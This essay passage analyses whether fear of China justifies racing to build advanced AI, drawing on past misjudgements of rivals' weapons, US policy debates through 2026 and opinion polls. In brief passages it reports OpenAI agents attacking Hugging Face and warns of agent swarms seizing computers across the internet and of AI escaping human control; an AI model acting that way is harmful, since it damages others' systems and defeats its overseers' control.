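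China's nuclear build-up may be another example of this. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many people in Washington see a sprint towards parity with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws a different explanation from Chinese sources: since the 1960s, the size of the force has followed leaders' judgements about who their main adversary is. If Chinese leaders fear that American sensors and missile defences will improve, more warheads are a natural precaution, though American planners still have to deal with them whatever the reason.

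A simple model shows why intentions matter so much. Suppose each government can race or hold back, and gives each outcome a score. The scores are invented, and different ones would change how sure a fearful government must be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself.

| Outcome for this government | A fearful government | An ambitious government |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
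| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A fearful government expects a payoff of 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing, so holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. An ambitious government expects 3p + 2 from racing, which is always more than 4p, so it races however likely it thinks the rival is to hold back.

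Rendall and colleagues worry that China, which may not be racing now, could feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. If a fearful government is 75 percent sure that its rival will hold back, it holds back too. If talk of winning the race, or of bombing data centres, lowers its confidence to 60 percent, it starts racing although its aims haven't changed, and from outside it looks exactly like an ambitious government.

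The model doesn't support restraint for anyone sure that China is ambitious, because reassuring China would then be useless and American restraint would give it the lead. Real governments also don't fit neatly into either category. The PLA's newspaper calls for being first, the Party's journal warns about human survival, and Zhipu wants a model that trains itself. American threats and boasts probably help Chinese officials who want to go faster win the argument against those who don't.

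## Past misjudgements of a rival's weapons

A government that races out of fear acts on a belief about its rival, and such beliefs have often been wrong. The United States raced against a German atomic bomb and a Soviet missile force that barely existed. It also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and for most of two decades it did not realise how large a secret Soviet biological weapons programme was.

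### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the American project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work. Compton assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as American ones. The fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped Compton argue for a faster American project.

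German scientists understood the physics. But in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to building a bomb, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one soon. They kept only a modest reactor project.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that German work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort, replied in January 1944 that reports of German raw materials "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the threat.

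Better evidence came in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that this discovery came eight months before the first American bomb test.

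The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and in August 1945 the US dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory when it became clear that there was no race. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) quotes an account in which officials threatened Rotblat with deportation if he told colleagues why he was leaving.

In 1942 even a modest chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs was a strong reason to build one, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start. The case for hurrying became much weaker after 1943. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after the decision to build the bomb. An earlier search for German factories might have shown sooner whether Germany was building one. But Groves had little reason to want to find out, because the fear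 of a German bomb could justify almost anything the project did.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same type of rocket. American officials and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". In 1959 the Secretary of Defense said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. With enough missiles, the Soviets might destroy most American bombers on the ground.

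*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

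The agencies' forecast of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. They had detected Soviet missile tests but had never found a missile base. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts worked out that building a force of the expected size could require up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The usual explanation for the failure to find bases was that American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

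That explanation was weaker than it sounds. Suppose the planes had covered only a quarter of the likely areas, and that the photographs would have revealed any base there. A force of 140 launchers, with eight at each base, needs about 18 bases. If the Soviets had scattered them at random, the chance that all 18 lay outside the photographed areas would be 0.75^18, or about 0.6 percent. The real chance was higher because nobody places missile bases at random. Still, even when coverage is patchy, finding no bases is good evidence against a large force, though only weak evidence against a small one.

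The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was cumbersome and could not stay fuelled for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few while their engineers developed a better one. American analysts had assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy a missile they kept testing.

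The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, but three months later the US recovered its first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, described the missile gap as a hoax. That September a new intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still estimated about 50. According to Belfield, the US had about 40 ICBMs by then.

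The forecasts tended to match the forecasters' interests. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. A large Soviet force strengthened the case for Air Force bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy were competing for the same money. Yet the Army and Navy came closest to the truth, so a motive to shade a forecast is a reason to check it but doesn't prove it wrong.

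Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed missile gap to attack President Eisenhower's administration, and Kennedy narrowly won the 1960 election. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare also helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War. Belfield thinks it may have brought forward the American missile build-up by around five years, though this can only be a guess. The US did not slow its build-up after learning the truth about the gap.

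Earlier satellites would have corrected the error. More openness within the government might have corrected it too, since the Air Force did not share its long list of suspected missile sites with the other agencies until an intelligence committee demanded it in writing.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

A decade earlier, American analysts had made the opposite mistake, which may partly explain why they were so reluctant to assume the best about Soviet missiles. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) notes that the agency repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the mid-1953 date again after the test, three days before President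 Truman announced it on 23 September. War on the Rocks reports that Groves had predicted the Soviets would need 20 years.

The analysts' main reason was an apparent shortage of uranium. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore, and the US and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. But from late 1946 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. At the time, the whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year.

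CIA analysts calculated from the calcium reports that the Soviets seemed to be building two large reactors. They kept the later date because they thought the Soviets did not have enough uranium to run them, but the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts had also based their timetable on American experience, without allowing enough for what Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

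The Soviet Union profited from this mistake because it could finish its bomb while the US still expected its monopoly to last for years, but no American group obviously did. After the surprise, Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a second shock in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the Americans.

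The calcium evidence could have corrected the forecast two years before the test. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from spies. They also spent little time on the subject. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

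In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them, the US and the Soviet Union removed on-site inspection from the British draft, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional hearing that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, just before they signed.

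Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and that no more than about 15 percent of the activity at any of its sites was civilian. Western governments meanwhile closed intelligence desks and moved or retired their experts, because they thought only nuclear weapons really mattered. In 1979, the year anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

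The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. The Russian government admitted it in 1992.

The scientists, generals and weapons officials who ran the programme gained most from its secrecy. Believing that the treaty was working also suited Western governments, because it let them spend less on defences and intelligence. Inspections might have exposed the programme, though inspectors would have had to tell a weapons factory from a vaccine factory. Even without inspections, a more serious inquiry into the Sverdlovsk outbreak was possible.

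The Soviets misjudged their rival too. According to Davis, they did not believe that the US would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons. Until mid-1971, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret programme. In a 2012 book, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested that these reports may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, though the surviving documents don't settle the question.

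Experts still disagree about how dangerous the programme was. Davis writes that the Soviets had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. People who have badly underestimated a threat may afterwards be too ready to believe the worst.

### Why these judgements went wrong

Soviet secrecy made all three Soviet cases harder to judge and contributed to both underestimates and overestimates. It hid the bomb and the biological weapons programme, but also the shortage of missiles. Where analysts lacked evidence, they relied on assumptions, often based on what their own country had done or planned to do. Compton assumed that Germany would make the same choice as the US, and the CIA assumed that the Soviet bomb would take as long as the American one. Soviet officials assumed that Americans would cheat on a treaty because they planned to cheat on it too.

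Worst-case planning made the fears hard to dispel. Groves would not rule out a German bomb until every suspicious report had been explained, a standard that intelligence can almost never meet. Preparing for the worst is sensible when the preparations are harmless, but much less so when they create new dangers, as a nuclear arms race does.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence warrants. The political scientist Jack Snyder explains one cause of it in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Groups with a narrow interest in military spending or expansion support each other's projects and justify them as necessary for national survival. They often come to believe their own arguments, and so does the public. These groups are especially persuasive when they have information that others cannot check, as the Air Force did with its list of missile sites. Rendall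 and colleagues cite Snyder's work to argue that technology companies may now be exaggerating the Chinese threat.

Public debate often fails to expose weak claims. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* concludes that it failed to do so before the US invaded Iraq in 2003. The Cato Institute says new leaders learn to repeat exaggerated claims about threats because it seems politically safe or because they believe them.

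These cases can't show whether governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he had focused on overestimates. He replied that he meant the examples as a warning and had not tried to measure how common overestimates were.

### How AI differs

The United States could not obtain Soviet missiles to test, but anyone with enough chips can download Moonshot's Kimi and compare it with an American model. American agencies and independent researchers do this routinely. Their estimates of the lead differ by months, a far smaller error than the missile-gap forecast, which was at least 35 times too high. A politician who claimed that China's public models were years ahead would be easy to refute.

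Unreleased models and military systems are much harder to judge. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate how much computing power it holds, but the same chips can be used to run chatbots, train a secret model or plan a cyberattack. In that respect a data centre is more like a Biopreparat factory than a missile base. If engineers find a better way to train models, they may also be able to use it without constructing anything new that a satellite could photograph.

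American analysts could repeat the uranium mistake with chips by concluding that a country with much less computing power must be far behind. Copying or theft could make up part of the shortfall, much as espionage helped the Soviet bomb program. Analysts could also make the opposite error and take a Chinese company's talk of self-training models as literally as the CIA took Khrushchev's claim of mass production.

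Some evidence is available without access to the models. Belfield suggests tracking government spending, the location and use of computing power, and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Silence is harder to interpret in AI, because companies in both countries also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

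The US may also have less time to correct a mistake about AI. It took four years to discover that the missile gap was false, and 17 years after the treaty to learn how large the Soviet biological programme was. If AI advances as quickly as many forecasters now expect, a mistaken belief about whether China has a secret project could start a race, or let China finish the project unnoticed, in far less time.

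## How the China threat is used against pauses and regulation

Since 2023, American politicians and executives have used the fear of a Chinese lead in AI most often to oppose a pause. Some use it to oppose ordinary safety rules, including rules that would hardly slow anyone down. A few, most prominently Dario Amodei, use it to argue for a limited slowdown with tighter controls on China.

### From the 2023 open letter to the AI Action Plan

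In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt replied that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. The investor Bill Ackman said it would have been a mistake to delay the Manhattan Project and let the Nazis catch up. This was a poor comparison, because the Germans had made little progress towards a bomb. That June the investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance.

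No major developer paused, and the China argument was only one of several reasons. Companies were competing for customers, and some people who worried about AI thought the timing was wrong. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), recalls that a pause "made little sense" to him in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

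In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the threat from China to argue for government spending on AI. The first recommendation in its annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report contained hardly any evidence that China was racing to AGI.

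On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The order had not stopped anyone from training a model, so Sacks was citing China to argue against ordinary regulation rather than a pause.

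The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and called for faster construction of data centres and more military use of AI. It also called for research into how models work and government testing of frontier models for security risks, so the administration evidently thought some safety work was compatible with winning.

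It was less clear what they meant by winning. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how national security experts criticised the administration for letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China at about the same time. Many officials did not expect the first country with AGI to dominate the world, and the decision would be hard to explain if they had. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and that Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Biden's officials had mostly worried about China reaching AGI first, which is why they restricted chips. By September 2026 Bessent was saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. All of them called the contest a race, but only Bessent's view and those of some Biden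 officials come close to premise 1.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for serious dangers before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

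The next attempt was national. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That month the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who promoted the idea in the Senate, told a hearing that "America has to beat China in the AI race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and that the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell also wanted to "win against China". She nevertheless opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

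That vote showed that an appeal to China does not always succeed in Washington. Almost every senator accepted that there was a race, but this did not persuade them to abolish state laws. Trump turned to the courts in December 2025, signing an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. Companies spent heavily on the same cause. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

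The best argument against state laws is that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might conflict. The head of the American Edge Project argues that they would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. That could be true if the rules conflicted. But conflicting rules are a reason to replace the state laws with a single national law, and the ten-year ban would have left nothing in their place.

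Some state rules barely delay developers. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Complying takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training the next model.

Some writers object to even the shortest delay. *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, concedes that limiting the dangers of AI would be sensible in normal times, but argues that these are not normal times because "every delay on our end inadvertently helps Xi's AI advance". Taken literally, this would rule out even a test that takes a few hours. The argument is plausible only if the two countries are so close, and the stakes so high, that any delay could be fatal. With an American lead of several months, the two countries are not that close.

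### The debate of September 2026

Officials had settled on their position well before Coxon resigned. In June Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking this above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later Representative Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", and Senator Jim Banks spoke of "a moral race". Both were speaking in a discussion of export controls (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*), so they were using the threat mainly to argue for denying China chips.

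Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought the question of slowing down AI into national politics. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 170 million views within a week. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, points out that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings since 2023 but attracted far less attention. Smith suggests that people had become more willing to listen after the attack on Hugging Face, or after AI recently solved a famous mathematics problem.

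People who wanted a slowdown disagreed about how far it should go. Senator Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which asked companies and governments to slow how fast models improve without halting training. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, said they shared Amodei's concerns, and Altman added that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until at least 2027.

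Trump responded the next day by rejecting a slowdown. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the US was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins". He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces". He left room for some rules, saying "we can put guardrails", but seemed less open to them when he met Xi at the White House later that month. The two leaders agreed on an alert system for AI incidents, but according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

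House Speaker Mike Johnson was more categorical. On 13 September he told CNN that there could be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He proposed that company leaders meet with Congress to work out the right balance, and two days later he said that the companies could regulate themselves. His argument against a moratorium is reasonable if he meant a long halt by one country, but he offered no separate reason for his claim that legislation of any kind would lose the race.

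Bessent's position varied more than his "no day after tomorrow" line suggests. In mid-September he said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create. He told Axios on 2 October that the US would lose leverage in its negotiations with China if it lost the lead, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing else would matter. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he said companies worried about their own models "should slow down."

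Sacks had already given similar advice. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

This advice is hard to reconcile with the argument that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two strongest American models, and if they slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much as if Congress had ordered the same slowdown. Bessent and Sacks may have expected that the companies would not slow down, or that other American developers would take their place. They may also have objected mainly to government control of the industry, in which case China was not their main reason.

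Commentators were also divided. Marc Thiessen opposed a slowdown in his *Washington Post* column, and Leavy (2026) titled his article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar who is usually hawkish on China, was more open to the idea. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he argued that a country considering pausing or pacing AI must also get serious about making China hold back. Not every Republican agreed with Johnson. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, wanted "guardrails that protect Americans" as well as a lead over China, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

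### Amodei's case for slowing within the lead

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. Second, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and he worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

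His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

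The passage on China limits the second step. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because the Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. He agrees with Bessent that this would pose "grave danger". He writes that the Chinese projects might lose control of their AI by taking risks that American companies are trying to avoid, or might avoid those risks and be able to dominate democracies militarily.

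Under the plan, the China threat therefore limits how long the slowdown can last, whereas Johnson uses the threat to rule out any slowdown. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, had combined the same two ideas in testimony to Congress, calling for "decisive action to ensure America prevails" but arguing that winning the race was not enough without dealing with the risks.

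Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is probably only three to nine months. Using all of it to slow down would provide nine months at most, and China would have caught up by the end. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead. The US could have both the extra time and the lead only if China slowed down as well, or if export controls extended the lead to the year or two that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. His plan therefore depends more on its third step, the agreement with China, than its order suggests. He called the possibility of China refusing to slow down his "toughest dilemma" in a television interview the day after the essay appeared.

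Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and competitive debate, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei goes from a Chinese lead to military domination without supplying the steps in between, which in debating terms he calls "an incomplete link chain". He wants to know what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and whether it could deploy the result at scale before the other side found a countermeasure. In his view, a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect it nor recover would be a serious strategic advantage, unlike a higher place in a ranking of models.

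Bauschard is right about this gap. Amodei's one example is AI-driven drones, and factories matter more for drones than a few months' lead in frontier models. Someone could still try to fill the gap by appealing to a cyberattack or an intelligence explosion, and Amodei's account of accelerating research points towards the second. But the essay's claim about domination is much stronger than its example supports.

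Bauschard is less fair when he sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption that it would obey the Chinese state. Amodei's passage on China allows for both, since he expects domination only if Chinese developers avoid losing control. Bauschard is more persuasive when he warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time, and tempt it to act first against Taiwan or American AI projects.

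Other critics question Amodei's impartiality. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He thinks evaluators without government power behind them would end up either too close to the company or too weak to check it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread through economies, had already criticised the company's views on China in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accusing it of "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs" and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

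In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly answered Karpf by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore uses the China threat to argue against a halt and for legal limits on speed, so the threat alone does little to settle how far AI development should be restrained.

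### The part technology companies have played

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published "When the Chips Are Down", a study of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. The study traces the story to American reactions to China's 2017 AI plan. According to a *New Yorker* report, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

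In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying because the firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China while asking for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts. In its 2025 suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

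The companies do not all want the same policy. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were copying American models. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both say they want the US to win, and each recommends the policy that suits its own business. That shared goal is compatible with either policy, so it does not by itself explain why they chose different ones.

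These examples show that companies have repeatedly used the story to their advantage, but not how many politicians it persuaded. The study collected occasions on which companies talked about China, so it can't show what Congress would have done if they hadn't. The study acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Transformer also discloses an interest, since its main funder supported some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip controls.

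Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls arms-race language "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. On the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, David Edelman said that talk of a race in the US seemed to him partly a justification that people add after they have chosen a policy. But he also thought that China had its own political and economic imperative to race.

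Some evidence suggests that the story affects China as well. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the security dilemma.

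People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. The Army and Navy had a budgetary motive to give low estimates of the Soviet missile force, but their estimates were the most accurate. People who want a slowdown have interests too, so ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave few people to listen to. Sacks pointed out that Amodei and Altman would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A company in first place might also like everyone else to slow down.

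Motives matter most when a speaker offers no evidence that others can check. Officials therefore had good reason to ask who would profit when Altman told them about a secret Chinese project. A company's motive hardly matters when it cites the number of advanced chips in China, because independent researchers can count them.

### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that most Americans want the US to lead in AI but would accept slower development to have safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the US in its technology rivalry with China. About four in five thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 percent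 wanted development as fast as possible with fewer rules. This result is more convincing because it runs against the sponsor's interests.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, asked about China in a poll of roughly 1,000 Americans in mid-2024. Half thought the US should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 percent preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. In another question, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

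The wording of that second question favoured caution. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so respondents could choose it on grounds of national security. It also omitted the risk that Johnson and Bessent warn about, that this approach could let China take the lead.

In 2023 the same institute asked about 1,000 voters whether they wanted to slow AI development down or speed it up, without presenting the choice as a race with China. 72 percent wanted to slow it down and 8 percent to speed it up. The share who wanted to go faster was almost three times as high in the 2024 question about China. But the two questions were asked a year apart and offered different choices, so the comparison can't show that mentioning China caused the increase. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask two randomly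 chosen groups the same question about a slowdown and mention China to only one.

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came fairly close in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China in AI, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or none of these. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. They also said how far they agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

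On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and many saw no conflict between them. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment, which suggests that the risks a speaker mentions can shift opinion. However, Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending, not about slowing AI development, and they did so in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Giving up some American advantages was an abstract idea for most people then, and neither side had yet spent $100 million trying to influence their views on it.

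## Whether the threat justifies racing

Even if a Chinese lead in AI could be decisive and China would use it to dominate, the US would still have to weigh that danger against the dangers of racing, which is the comparison in premise 4. Most of the careful work on this comparison comes from opponents of racing. They accept the racers' view of how powerful AI will become, but argue that such powerful AI makes racing look worse.

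### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think anyone who wants to race must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. They ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

In that case, China would have to regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and act before the project succeeded. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Chinese leaders might gamble on a limited attack on data centres and chip plants, using hackers, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon, and hope that the US would not answer with a full nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

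They see only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the US would not need to race against it. The US might hide its project, but its electricity use and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away, and Soviet spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project. Or China might believe that it could still win, but then the race would be close and the US would have no time to spare for safety.

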